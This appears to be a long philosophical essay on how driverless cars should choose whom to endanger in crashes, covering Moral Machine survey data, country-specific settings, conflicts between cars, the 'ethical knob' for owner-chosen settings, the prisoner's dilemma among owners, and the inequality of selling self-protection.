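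The survey's sample is also a problem. In a New Yorker article, *A Study on Driverless-Car Ethics Offers a Troubling Look Into Our Values*, Lester (2019) reports that about 70% of respondents were male college graduates. Awad and colleagues admit that people selected themselves and that the sample may not represent any country. They reply that the clusters match cultural groupings other researchers had already established, and that their users resemble the people likely to adopt driverless cars early. The match suggests that the differences between countries aren't just noise. The resemblance to early adopters is less reassuring, because the cars might also hit pedestrians who don't resemble them.

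The design of the survey may have distorted the answers too, because users couldn't ask the car to ignore a characteristic. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, put similar choices to 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. When participants had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women, but when they could also ask for equal treatment, 97.9% did.

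The Moral Machine researchers replied that the equality option was the only one that didn't mention killing. Bigman and Gray could just as accurately have described it as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. In a second study with more neutral wording, 93% still wanted cars to ignore sex, but support for ignoring age fell from 77% to 61%. The researchers also published data from 585,531 users who had adjusted sliders to show how much each characteristic should matter. These users mostly kept their preference for the young but wanted equal treatment for people of different status. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair point out that each slider started at a position based on the user's earlier answers, and people may not like to contradict themselves.

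The preference for saving more people seems robust, but the preferences about sex and status seem to come largely from forcing people to choose. The preference about age is still unsettled. Paulo and colleagues found less support for ignoring age in their 2025 survey than Bigman and Gray did, and they suggest that the wording may explain the difference.

More recent work has reused the Moral Machine data. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026), for example, uses it to study how societies might consent to a common policy. The paper treats 137 countries as voters, each with its own weights on 24 moral features. This method could help countries compromise, but the weights still come from whoever visited the website.

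### Cars that change at the border

Azim Shariff, another of the Moral Machine researchers, told Lester that he leans towards adjusting each car model to the country where it will drive, because exported algorithms might otherwise start to look like moral colonialism. Udo Di Fabio, the former constitutional judge who led Germany's ethics commission, worries about letting autocratic governments change the code. He imagines China asking for cars that favour people with high scores in its social-credit system, which rates citizens on their civic behaviour.

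Shariff is talking about what people value and Di Fabio about what governments might demand, and the two can differ. In the Moral Machine data, Chinese users cared less about status than American users did. If China's government asked for cars that favoured highly rated citizens, those answers would hardly support the request.

The two men also agree more than they seem to. When Lester asked about the prejudices in the data, Shariff said they suggest we shouldn't leave decisions entirely to the public. So he accepts some limit on local values, though he doesn't say what the limit is. One option would be to forbid using status, sex or similar features everywhere, and let countries set other weights, such as how much to favour the larger group.

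The treatment of jaywalkers shows why some local variation might be justified. Users in poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of people who cross illegally, and Awad and colleagues think this is because they see rules broken more often and punished less. In cities with few crossings, people may also have no legal place to cross. A car designed for a rich country, and programmed to give much less weight to the safety of pedestrians who break the rules, would put these people in more danger through no fault of their own.

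Adapting cars to each country could reduce conflict between programs, as long as every maker followed the same local rule. Cars on the same road would then share a setting, and software could switch settings when a car crossed a border. Conflicts would be more likely if makers exported their home country's rules unchanged, or if a country set no rule and each company chose its own.

### Two cars and one gap

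Even cars with identical values can interfere with each other. In this invented case, two driverless cars travel side by side in the outer lanes of a three-lane, one-way street, with the middle lane empty. A pedestrian steps out in front of each car, too close for either to stop. A car that brakes in its lane has a 0.30 chance of killing the pedestrian ahead. A car that swerves into the middle lane misses the pedestrian, but if both swerve, they collide. The table gives total expected deaths.

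| | Right-hand car brakes | Right-hand car swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **Left-hand car brakes** | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| **Left-hand car swerves** | 0.30 | 0.80 |

Both cars have a harm-minimising setting, and each expects the other to hold its lane. If the other car did so, swerving would cut expected deaths from 0.60 to 0.30. Both cars therefore swerve into the same gap, and expected deaths rise to 0.80. Two cars with no ethics settings would have braked and done less harm.

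The result depends on the numbers. If a collision in the gap caused only 0.50 expected deaths, two swerving cars would still do better than two braking ones.

A more careful car would allow for the possibility that the other one swerves. If that probability is q, the expected deaths are

Swerving: 0.30 + 0.50q

Braking: 0.60 − 0.30q

Swerving is better only if q, the probability that the other car swerves, is below 0.375. If both cars calculate that the other will probably swerve, both brake and neither uses the gap. A random draw would help here, for reasons unrelated to fairness. If each car swerved with a probability of 0.375, expected deaths would be about 0.49. A simple convention, such as giving the gap to the car on the left, would lower them to 0.30.

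The example so far involves no disagreement about whose life counts. To add one, suppose a child is in front of the left-hand car and two elderly people are in front of the right-hand car, each with a 0.30 chance of dying if the car brakes. The left-hand car's maker counts a child as three people, while the other maker counts everyone equally.

If the left-hand car takes the gap, the elderly people face 0.60 expected deaths. If the right-hand car takes it, the child faces 0.30, which the left-hand car's maker counts as 0.90. Each program therefore favours its own car taking the gap, even if each car can predict exactly what the other will do. A right-of-way rule could still prevent the collision, as long as both makers consider a collision worse than giving way, but it would not settle whether a child should count for more.

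Many moral disagreements between makers would never involve two cars. A single car that has to choose between hitting a child and hitting an elderly person may choose wrongly, but another maker's program elsewhere doesn't make the outcome worse. Conflicting programs can cause extra deaths only when at least two driverless cars affect each other's options in the same emergency. Such emergencies must be rarer than those in which a single car has to choose whom to hit, but they would become more common as driverless cars replaced human-driven ones.

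### When differences help

Geary and Gouk (2020), in *Altruistic Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving with Sparse Rewards*, analysed a similar problem in everyday driving. One car is approaching a stopped vehicle and wants to move into the next lane, where a second car wants to keep going. If each assumes that the other will give way, they crash. Geary and Gouk give each car an altruism value α between 0 and 1, and the car values an outcome at

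r* = (1 − α) × own reward + α × other car's reward

Suppose a car gains 1 from going first and 0 from giving way, and α is the weight it places on the other car's gain. It then values going first at 1 − α and giving way at α, so it pushes ahead if α is below 0.5 and gives way if α is above 0.5. Two egoistic cars crash, and two altruistic cars each wait for the other, but an egoistic car and an altruistic one don't conflict. If α is drawn at random for each car, half of all pairs conflict, and in half of those conflicts both cars give way.

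Geary and Gouk reduced the share to 39% by making each car account for the other's altruism. But they assumed that each car has access to the other's altruism value, which rival makers would have to disclose or the software would have to estimate.

Giving every car the same program may not solve the problem either. Qi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination*, cite reports of driverless cars from the same company blocking one another at narrow junctions and in car parks. Identical cars in symmetrical positions make the same choice at the same moment, so both go or both wait. Qi and colleagues designed a strategy that keeps several plans open and settles on one as the other car's movements show what it will do, much as human drivers do. The strategy works whether or not the cars are identical, as long as both cooperate, but the analysis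 covers only two cars at a time.

Simulations of ordinary traffic also suggest that whether cars are selfish matters more than whether they are programmed differently. *Altruistic Maneuver Planning for Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-agent Advantage Actor-Critic* (2021) found significantly fewer collisions with altruistic driverless cars than with egoistic ones. *Socially-Compatible Behavior Design of Autonomous Vehicles with Verification on Real Human Data* (2020) paired an egoistic car with different partners in a simulated roundabout. The courteous partner kept the greatest distance and cleared the conflict fastest, so an egoistic car and a courteous one did better together than two egoistic cars.

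*Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersection* (2019) simulated four cars at a junction without traffic lights. There were no collisions when all four cars were "angelic", when a "demonic" car replaced one of them, or when all four were of an intermediate type. Cars did collide in a group with one irrational car, which suggests that unpredictability may be more dangerous than selfishness.

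None of these studies tested two makers' ethics settings together in the same crash, and direct evidence on that seems to be missing. Geisslinger and colleagues compared their ethical, selfish and standard planners separately, not on a shared road. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* used 683 simulated scenarios to test how one car's way of measuring risk affects the whole traffic situation, but it still examined only one car's program. A proper test would mix several settings in different proportions in the same emergencies, then compare the deaths with those in a fleet that only brakes.

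### Rules, messages and caution

Shared traffic rules already prevent many conflicts, because drivers can agree on who goes first without having the same values. Even an imperfect rule can help. *Evaluation of Coordination Strategies for Underground Automated Vehicle Fleets in Mixed Traffic* (2025) found that adopting any of the strategies tested improved safety, though none was best on every map. But Qi and colleagues note that fixed priorities fail when another vehicle doesn't follow them. Few traffic laws specify who may use the last gap in an emergency.

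Cars could also tell each other what they are about to do. In *CoSel*, Li, Que and colleagues (2026) simulated connected cars that share their detections and plans. In 72 scenarios where a car's own sensors missed the pedestrians, it crashed in 50 when its planner worked alone and in 19 when the same planner could use shared detections. That test measured the value of sharing detections, not plans. Each car can also send the others its plan for the next two seconds. The others treat a plan to stop as reliable, because a car can stop whatever anyone else does, but they treat a plan to keep moving only as a clue. In the two-car case, one car could signal that it was braking, which would show the other that the gap was free.

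However, the cars that exchange plans in this design all run the same system. Qi and colleagues warn that delays, interference and ambiguous protocols are a particular problem between different kinds of vehicle, and there is little time before a crash to sort out a misunderstanding. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) tested driving models on hazards that appear suddenly in a car's path. Braking could not prevent some collisions, but only when the car had half a second's notice, and these made up 22% to 28% of those cases. At 50 km/h, a car travels about seven metres in that time.

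A law could keep cars from steering into the same gap by requiring every car to brake in its lane, but this might cause more crashes than it prevented. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) found that steering strategies avoided 81% of simulated collisions, compared with 45% for emergency braking alone. Above about 56 km/h, braking alone avoided none. These figures overstate the benefit of steering if another car is heading for the same space.

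The time left before impact also makes a large difference. With more than 1.3 seconds, the steering strategies avoided every collision, but with 0.7 seconds or less, no strategy avoided more than 27%. A car that slows down near parked vehicles and busy crossings gains some time, and makers who disagree about whose life counts could all program their cars to do this.

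## Letting owners choose the ethics setting

If carmakers and governments cannot agree on how much each person's safety should count, one response is to let each owner or passenger choose the car's ethics setting instead.

### The analogy with medical consent

The philosopher Jason Millar argued for letting owners choose the setting in Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014). He imagines a driverless car approaching a narrow tunnel on a single-lane mountain road. A child runs out, trips and blocks the entrance. The car can either hit the child or swerve into the wall beside the tunnel and kill its passenger.

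Millar thinks no answer is right for every such case, and that the choice amounts to an end-of-life decision for the passenger. Hospitals generally leave such decisions to the person most directly affected. A patient with cancer decides whether to have chemotherapy, and a dying patient decides whether the staff should attempt resuscitation. Doctors who impose treatment without consent act paternalistically, and Millar argues that designers who fix the outcome at the tunnel would do the same. A very old passenger might always want to save the child, and Millar thinks the car should respect that.

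He doesn't expect owners to answer questions about every possible crash. Hospital staff ask for explicit consent only when a matter is serious enough, and he suggests that designers use a similar test.

The proposal also fits the familiar liberal idea that when people disagree deeply about morality, as they do about religion, a state can let them live by their own views instead of picking one for everybody. Pan (2022), in *Autonomous cars*, a set of slides on Gogoll and Müller's work, describes this as the common solution, on the grounds that neither governments nor manufacturers have the moral authority to decide, so the individual should.

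A passenger who picks a self-protective setting risks someone else's life, such as the child's, whereas a patient who refuses chemotherapy risks her own. A reader of Practical Ethics, an Oxford philosophy blog, suggested a closer medical comparison, in which two patients need the same donated organ and the doctors let one of them decide who gets it. Most people would keep the organ for themselves.

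Consent does support part of Millar's proposal. An adult riding alone can agree to give up some protection for the sake of people outside the car, because the added risk falls on that adult. So the analogy supports letting owners give people outside more protection than a harm-minimising setting would, but not less.

Millar would not allow a program that swerved only to avoid males. In the blog post, the philosopher Roger Crisp asks why an owner's convictions should count within certain limits but not beyond them. He finds it simpler to suppose that the tunnel case has a right answer that nobody knows yet, although people know enough to rule out sexist answers. Owners could still choose among the remaining answers. But if ignorance is the only reason for letting them choose, they should have fewer options as people learn more.

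Crisp then gives an argument, influenced by the philosopher Will MacAskill, that would shrink it a lot. People disagree about whether a driver may hit the child to save herself, but hardly anyone thinks she would do wrong by hitting the wall. A driver who wants the lowest chance of acting wrongly should therefore choose the wall, and other things being equal, driverless cars should be programmed to do the same. One reader replied that people approve of this sacrifice because the driver makes it freely, and few would approve of forcing it on her. Another pointed out that the passenger might also be a child.

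### Bad choices and who answers for them

Patrick Lin has called letting people choose their own ethics settings a "terrible idea". One of his reasons, according to Nyholm (2018) in *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars*, is that some owners might choose on the basis of racism or some other unacceptable outlook. A maker could avoid this by leaving out such options, as Millar would.

Lin also objects that adjustable settings shift blame from the company to the customer. The customer would have decided in advance whom to endanger. The company could then say that the customer had chosen the outcome, even though the company had decided which outcomes to offer.

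Nyholm sees a possible advantage in giving owners some choice, because it would be easier to hold them responsible for what their cars did. Lin's objection still stands, since blaming the owner doesn't excuse the maker. Nyholm suggests a compromise in which everyone's car must stay within certain limits but owners may, for example, choose to be more altruistic than others are expected to be. The medical analogy supports roughly this part of Millar's proposal.

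### The ethical knob

*The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) describes a choice of settings in more detail, using an imaginary control with three positions. An altruist car always sacrifices its passengers to save people outside. An impartial car counts every life equally and minimises deaths, settling ties by a preset preference or a random draw. An egoist car always protects its passengers.

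| Who will die, depending on the manoeuvre | Altruist | Impartial | Egoist |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian or one passenger | Passenger dies | Preset preference or random draw | Pedestrian dies |
| Several pedestrians or one passenger | Passenger dies | Passenger dies | Pedestrians die |
| Several pedestrians or one passer-by | Passer-by dies | Passer-by dies | Passer-by dies |

The knob makes no difference in the last row, because the passenger is safe whatever happens. Contissa and his co-authors say the car should then minimise deaths. So even with a knob, somebody other than the owner has to write a rule for choosing between people outside the car.

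That rule is open to dispute. Suppose going straight has a 0.9 chance of killing one pedestrian, while swerving has a 0.6 chance of killing each of three passers-by. Under a rule that protects whoever is worst off, the car would swerve, because 0.6 is lower than 0.9, but this doubles expected deaths from 0.9 to 1.8. Contissa and colleagues reject this second rule because someone who didn't know which of the four people they would be should prefer the car to go straight. Their reasoning is persuasive, but an owner who disagreed couldn't use the knob to express that.

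The altruist setting can also lead to more deaths. If a car on this setting has four people on board and one pedestrian in front of it, it kills the four to save the pedestrian, even though three of them may not have chosen the setting.

Contissa and colleagues also describe a knob that turns smoothly. Its position x is the weight on a passenger's life, and 1 − x is the weight on the life of someone outside. If p is the passenger's chance of dying when the car swerves, and q is the pedestrian's chance of dying when it goes straight, the car swerves when

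x / (1 − x) < q / p

In their example x is 0.6, so the passenger counts for 1.5 times as much as the pedestrian. If p is 0.5 and q is 0.9, the right-hand side is 1.8 and the car swerves. If q falls to 0.7, the right-hand side is 1.4 and the car goes straight, although an impartial car would still swerve.

At the far end of the dial, an owner might value their own life 99 times as highly as a stranger's. Suppose swerving carries a 2% risk of killing the owner, and going straight will certainly kill a pedestrian. The car multiplies the owner's 2% risk by 99 and gets 1.98, which is more than the 1 it assigns to the pedestrian's certain death, so it goes straight. Contissa and colleagues doubt that the law should excuse this, and think legislators or courts would have to decide how much selfishness to allow.

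### What the knob would do to liability

A driver who kills someone to save her own life can sometimes plead necessity. The details vary between countries, but she generally has to show that she was in present danger of serious injury, that she hadn't caused the danger and couldn't otherwise avoid it, and that she acted proportionately. Contissa and colleagues think this defence could cover a driver who stays on course to save herself, even if several pedestrians die.

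A programmer has a weaker claim to the necessity defence because he is not in danger himself. They doubt that any legal system would accept a program that killed several pedestrians to save one passenger. With a knob, the passenger decides, and because the passenger's own life is at stake, the defence might apply again. Citing Lin, they say the manufacturer would be liable if it let users select an illegal setting. Otherwise, it would be no more liable than the maker of an ordinary car. The passenger might still owe compensation, and insurers would presumably charge more for an egoist setting.

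The appeal to necessity seems the weakest part of the proposal. The defence requires a present danger, but an owner might set the knob at home, months before any crash. Contissa and colleagues answer that the owner anticipated a threat to the owner's own life. Planning usually makes a killing harder to excuse, though, and they accept that setting the knob in advance removes another excuse. A driver who stays on course can say she merely failed to act, whereas an owner who set the knob chose both what the car would do and what it would not.

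The answer would also depend on the country, since the English court in the Dudley and Stephens case rejected necessity as a defence to murder.

### A car that sets its own knob

In a later version, the car chooses the ethics setting itself. In *A genetic approach to the Ethical Knob*, Iacca, Lagioia and colleagues (2020) simulated cars that learn from collisions how to trade off passengers' preferences against social values. They used a genetic algorithm, which tests many neural networks, keeps the ones that score best, makes altered copies of them and repeats the process.

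A student's lecture notes, cartabinaria's *Lesson 5_Ethical_Knob*, describe the scoring. A car gains points if it swerves when the average car would have gone straight, and loses points if it goes straight when the average car would have swerved. A car therefore scores well only by taking more risk on itself than the others do. According to the notes, the knob now shows the car's own assessment of whose lives matter more in a given situation, rather than the passengers' moral attitude, which is only one of the inputs.

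That removes most of Millar's reason for having a knob. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) moves further from owner choice. It proposes software that learns moral behaviour from human feedback, much as chatbots do, with one version based on utilitarian ethics and another on Kant's. The people who give the feedback would shape the car's values, and they need not include anyone who rides in it.

### How self-protection spreads

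Gogoll and Müller object that personal settings would put owners in a prisoner's dilemma, where each person does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, but everyone ends up worse off than if they had all cooperated. They argue that this would happen even if every owner were sensible and every available setting were legal.

These invented figures show how it works for two owners who often meet on the road. Each can choose a harm-minimising or a self-protective setting. Each cell gives the first owner's yearly risk of death per million, then the second's.

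| | Second car minimises harm | Second car protects itself |
|---|---|---|
| **First car minimises harm** | 2 and 2 | 4 and 1 |
| **First car protects itself** | 1 and 4 | 3 and 3 |

If the second car minimises harm, the first owner can cut their risk from 2 to 1 by switching to self-protection. If the second car protects itself, switching cuts the first owner's risk from 4 to 3. Self-protection is safer for the first owner either way, and the same reasoning applies to the second, so both choose it. Each then faces a risk of 3, when it would have been 2 if both cars had minimised harm.

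The same thing happens in a large fleet. If a share s of all cars is self-protective and cars meet at random, the risks are

Self-protective owner: 1 + 2s

Harm-minimising owner: 2 + 2s

Average owner: 2 + s

Choosing the self-protective setting over the harm-minimising one always lowers an owner's annual risk of death by one in a million, so owners are always tempted to switch. But each owner who switches raises other people's risk by a total of two in a million. Once everyone has switched, a million owners suffer three deaths a year instead of two.

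Pan summarises an example from Gogoll and Müller. Three people are in two cars, and each person is equally likely to be in either. If the cars minimise harm, the person travelling alone dies. If the cars are selfish, the expected number of deaths is 1.5, assuming each car is equally likely to save its own occupants while those in the other die. Before anyone knows who will sit where, each person's chance of dying is therefore one in three with harm-minimising cars and one in two with selfish ones. Gogoll and Müller conclude that even selfish people have a reason to want the same setting in every car.

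### What people say they would buy

The dilemma arises only if people would choose to protect themselves. The best-known evidence comes from *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016), which reports six online surveys of people in the United States. The surveys ran between June and November 2015 and paid each participant 25 cents.

| Participants | Question | Result |
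|---|---|---|
| 182 | Is it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians? | 76% said yes |
| 451 | Should a car sacrifice its passenger to save others? | 23% approved when it would save one pedestrian, and approval rose with the number saved |
| 259 | How likely would you be to buy each car, imagining a family member with you? (out of 100) | Median 19 for a harm-minimising car, 50 for a self-protective one |
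| 267 | How would you divide 100 points between programs? | A car that kills its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 for morality, 50 as a program for other people's cars and 33 as one to buy |
| 376 | Should the law enforce such a sacrifice? (out of 100) | Average below 50 in every scenario |
| 393 | How likely would you be to buy a car if the government did or did not require it to minimise casualties? (out of 100) | Median 21 with the requirement, 59 without |

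People mostly admired harm-minimising cars and were happy for others to have them, but were less keen to own one. They also disliked the idea of the government requiring such cars. In the last survey, even when participants imagined only themselves dying to save ten pedestrians, their average support for regulation was between 36 and 48 out of 100. Bonnefon and his co-authors warn that a legal requirement could cause more deaths than it prevented if it put people off driverless cars, which are safer in other ways.

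The figures show less selfishness than the phrase "social dilemma" suggests. A third of the purchase points is well short of half, but it's not a refusal. Participants were also lukewarm about the self-protective car, with half putting their chance of buying it at 50 or below. Nobody was spending money, and in every scenario someone was certain to die. Bonnefon and colleagues say their results reflect public feeling at the very start of the debate and might not last.

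Later work partly confirms the gap. The 2025 review *Towards Developing Socially Compliant Automated Vehicles* describes a 2023 online study by Joo and Kim. Participants rated harm-minimising programs as more ethical and better for society, but trusted selfish programs more and were more willing to pay extra for them.

Another study makes it harder to assume that nearly everyone would turn the knob to egoist. In *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, Frank and colleagues asked people to judge crashes as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. Most participants who took the passenger's view still favoured sacrificing the passenger, although they were more willing to sacrifice the pedestrian than those who took the pedestrian's view. Participants judged what the car should do rather than which car they would buy, so the results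 don't contradict Bonnefon's surveys.

The wording of the surveys may matter too. A commentary also titled *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* argues that the purchase questions don't fully capture people's willingness to buy. It proposes asking, side by side, how willing people would be to buy each kind of car and to have others buy it. It suggests that people may decide with less uncertainty when they see all the questions together.

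Nyholm doubts that any of these attitudes can settle what cars should do. Most people had no experience of driverless cars when they answered and, like users of the Moral Machine, they didn't have to give reasons. Someone who wants a self-protective car but wants everyone else to have a harm-minimising one also couldn't defend that position to the others.

### How selfish an owner has to be

In the two-car table, an owner who switches to self-protection lowers their own risk by 1 and raises the other owner's by 2. An owner who cared about a stranger's safety at least half as much as their own would gain nothing by switching. The dilemma therefore arises only for owners who would set a smooth knob above about 0.67.

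Gogoll and Müller's prediction that generous owners would eventually give in also needs an extra assumption. As the share of self-protective cars grows, a generous owner's risk rises from 2 towards 4, but switching still lowers that risk by only 1 and raises the risk to others by 2. These numbers give the owner no new reason to switch. Generous owners might switch anyway because they resent being taken advantage of, and people often react that way, but that is a psychological claim that would need testing.

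The table also applies only if both parties have a setting to choose. Pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers don't. When a self-protective car meets a pedestrian, it moves risk onto someone who can neither retaliate nor cooperate in return. People who walk as much as they ride would still be worse off if everyone chose self-protection, but those who go everywhere by car might not be. Their reason to accept a common setting would have to be fairness to pedestrians.

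We also don't know how often the choice would matter. Based on Waymo's three or so serious or fatal crashes, and again assuming that one in ten involved a choice, someone riding 10,000 miles a year would have about an 11-in-a-million chance each year of a serious crash that involved one. Most of those crashes would probably not be fatal, so the invented risks of 1 to 4 per million are about as high as one could reasonably assume. Buyers may still care a lot about such small risks, because the idea of a car that would kill its owner is frightening. Bonnefon and colleagues expect crash choices to influence people's decisions far more than their rarity warrants.

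A speed setting would give owners more frequent chances to act selfishly. In an example from another comment on the Practical Ethics post, manufacturers discover that driving at 80% of the speed limit would prevent almost all collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, but would make journeys 25% longer. If owners were allowed to override the slower speed, the commenter expects that most would, because human drivers already take such risks to save time. Owners would face this choice on every trip, and they would get the benefit while people outside the car faced most of the danger.

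### Reputation, fleets and insurance

Social pressure can restrain selfish choices that other people can see. In 2016 Christoph von Hugo of Mercedes said that the company's driverless cars would always put their occupants first. Nyholm reports that there was an outcry and that von Hugo retracted the statement, saying it had been taken out of context. Nyholm suspects that many of the critics weren't thinking of themselves as future Mercedes owners, which would fit the surveys. But a company's policy is public, whereas other people wouldn't know a private owner's setting unless the car displayed it.

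A robotaxi company has different incentives from a private owner because some of its cars will meet each other. Suppose it chooses one setting for its whole fleet and cares only about its passengers. By the table's figures, self-protection lowers a passenger's risk by 1 when the other car belongs to someone else and raises it by 1 when both cars are the company's. Once more than half of its cars' encounters are with each other, a harm-minimising setting is safer for its passengers overall. They then escape the dilemma without any law, but the company's self-interest gives pedestrians no such protection.

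Insurance could change private owners' incentives more directly. Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, in slides also called *The Ethical Knob*, describe a simulation of 1,000 cars over 1,000 rounds. Each car starts with a random knob position and adjusts it based on experience, and selfish choices carry a cost, such as a higher premium or a fine. When the cost was low, the cars quickly became egoists. With a medium cost they settled more slowly, and with a high cost they became altruistic. These results are preliminary, and a model will almost inevitably produce less selfishness if selfishness costs enough, so the more useful question is how large the cost would have to be.

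The surcharge might not have to be very large. Suppose an owner would pay $10 a year to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of death, which is what self-protection is worth in the table. The selfish setting adds two in a million to other people's risk. If each death costs the insurer $8 million in compensation, covering that risk costs $16 a year, so an owner charged the full amount would be better off with the harm-minimising setting. If each death costs only $3 million, the surcharge is $6 and the owner keeps the selfish setting.

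For this to work, insurers would have to know which setting a car was using, and courts would have to make its owner liable for the extra deaths. The $16 surcharge also wouldn't deter an owner who would pay $20 a year to avoid the same risk, perhaps only because they had more money. They would pay it and go on endangering other people.

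## Whether protection for sale would entrench inequality

An insurance surcharge on the self-protective setting would make selfish owners pay for the danger they cause, but would also let income influence who faces that danger.

Most safety equipment already sold, such as a better seat belt, protects its user without making anyone else less safe. But when a car must choose whom to endanger in a crash, protecting one person shifts the danger to another. In the invented crash with the wall and the verge, braking instead of hitting the wall lowers the passenger's risk of death by 0.39 and raises the two pedestrians' combined risk by 0.56.

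Berkey, in *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, gives two examples in which the danger falls on people in human-driven vehicles. In the first, a bus with a driver and 30 passengers swerves round an animal on a cliffside road, into the path of a driverless car carrying one person. If the car stays in its lane, the bus driver will almost certainly swerve back, with a 90% chance of losing control and going over the cliff, which amounts to about 28 expected deaths. The car could instead steer into the rock face, which would almost always let the bus continue safely, but a self-protective car would stay in its lane because steering away carries a 10% risk of death for its occupant.

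In the second case, a small car with two people in it has stopped across a country road, and a driverless SUV cannot brake in time. If the SUV hits a concrete wall, its occupant faces a 2% risk of death and a 30% risk of serious injury. If it crosses the oncoming lane to the far shoulder, its occupant will probably be unhurt, but an oncoming truck might swerve and hit the small car. On Berkey's figures, crossing causes about 1.26 expected deaths in the small car, although the SUV would most likely hit nothing. Statistics like Waymo's, which leave out crashes without contact, would miss the deaths that this kind of protection causes.

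Berkey is concerned about people in human-driven vehicles because he expects driverless cars to be a luxury at first. If driverless cars prioritized their own passengers, people who couldn't afford one would bear the danger. So far, members of the public who ride in driverless cars mostly use robotaxis, so the divide between rich owners and poorer drivers has yet to appear in that form. It could appear quickly if carmakers started selling driverless cars to private buyers.

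### The Egoist, the Altruist and the Mercedes

Harari imagined the Toyota Altruist and the Toyota Egoist as a prediction of what a company would do if nobody stopped it. Prospect quotes him as saying that in a capitalist society, someone at Google or Toyota would leave the matter to market forces and let customers decide. According to *the philosophical car*, a post on a Tesla owners' forum, he later called the imaginary cars the Tesla Altruist and the Tesla Egoist in his book *21 Lessons*.

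Harari's models differ importantly from an ethical knob because a company can charge a different price for each. Suppose one buyer would pay $20 a year to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of death, while another, who values her life just as much but earns far less, would pay only $4. At any price in between, the first buys the Egoist, and the second doesn't but still has to share the road with it.

Buyers could also get protection by choosing a particular brand. In the 2016 interview that caused the outcry, Christoph von Hugo of Mercedes said of a car's choice between lives: "Save the one in the car." *Mercedes-Benz’s Self-Driving Cars Would Choose Passenger Lives Over Bystanders* (Morris, 2016) reports his reasoning that a car might sacrifice itself to save some pedestrians but can't predict what will happen to them next, so it should save the people it can certainly save.

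Uncertainty about whom the car can save doesn't justify always putting the passenger first. Suppose staying on course has a 90% chance of saving the passenger, and swerving has a 50% chance of saving each of three pedestrians. Swerving would still save more lives on average, 1.5 compared with 0.9. A car that calculates expected harm already gives less weight to people it is less likely to save.

Daimler, then the parent company of Mercedes, said that von Hugo had been misquoted. Jalopnik's *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians* reprints the company's statement that neither programmers nor automated systems may weigh the value of human lives. The statement also said that German law doesn't allow choosing one person over another, that Daimler had never decided to favour a car's occupants, and that it would concentrate on keeping its cars out of situations that require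 such a choice.

That statement would make it awkward to advertise an Egoist, at least in Germany, but it doesn't settle how much room a Mercedes should leave a cyclist when there is oncoming traffic.

According to Jalopnik, the remark sounded monstrous partly because Mercedes is a luxury brand, and people pictured a rich person's car running down someone poorer. Promising to save the pedestrians would have been bad for business too, since buyers would have learned that their car might kill them. A cheap car with the same program would be just as dangerous to each pedestrian, but price affects who is protected and who is put at risk. If the people inside the protected cars are usually rich and the people outside usually are not, many separate crashes add up to structural discrimination.

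### When only some owners can buy

The two-car example of the prisoner's dilemma assumed that every owner could choose self-protection for free. Suppose instead that it costs money and that a share p of cars has it. With the same invented figures, a buyer's yearly risk of death is 1 + 2p in a million, and any other owner's is 2 + 2p in a million.

| Share of cars with self-protection | Buyers | Other owners | Average owner |
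|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 20% | 1.4 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 2.6 | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| All | 3.0 | – | 3.0 |

When half the cars have the setting, the buyers' risk is back at 2, its level before anyone bought it, and everyone else's is 3. If more than half do, even the buyers are less safe than they were at the start. They still have a reason to keep paying, because giving up the setting would add 1 to their own risk.

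The price also changes who would support a common rule. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, even selfish owners have a reason to agree to a harm-minimising setting for everyone. But if only the richest fifth can afford self-protection, they would lose by agreeing, because a common rule would raise their risk from 1.4 to 2. Since rich people also tend to have more political influence, this is probably the strongest reason to think selling protection would entrench inequality as well as cause it.

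The advantage of buying protection might not last. Many features that began in expensive cars later became standard, and an ethics setting is software, which costs almost nothing to copy. If the price fell until most owners had bought self-protection, they would be worse off than under a common rule and might start to support one.

Pedestrians cannot buy such a setting. Suppose their risk is also 2 + 2p. If every car had self-protection, each owner would face a risk of 3 and each pedestrian a risk of 4. Making the setting cheap would remove the inequality between car owners but leave people without cars in the most danger.

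In *Driverless Cars and the Trolley Problem*, Adams complains that the well-known surveys by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan asked participants to imagine themselves as drivers or passengers and never sought the views of pedestrians or cyclists. Frank and colleagues later asked people to take a pedestrian's view.

### Equal safety, unequal shares

In the payoff example, selling protection causes extra deaths, so the harm test is enough to condemn it. The hypothetical case of the nine-to-one company, which Bracanović quotes, isolates the question of fairness because the total stays at 20 deaths. Eight more of those deaths occur outside the cars than with the company that splits them evenly.

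Whether this creates inequality depends on how much passengers and pedestrians overlap. If everybody in the city walked and rode equally often, each person's overall risk would be the same with either company. They would be safer in the car and less safe on the pavement, but nobody would gain at a neighbour's expense. It becomes unfair when some people nearly always ride and others nearly always walk, and more unfair if the walkers are poorer.

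In *The Moral Psychology of AI and the Ethical Opt-Out Problem*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan imagine one car model with two pedestrian deaths for every passenger death and another with seven. They ask whether society would accept the difference, whether consumers would rush to buy the second model and whether regulators should intervene. Real crash figures would be harder to interpret than these hypothetical ones.

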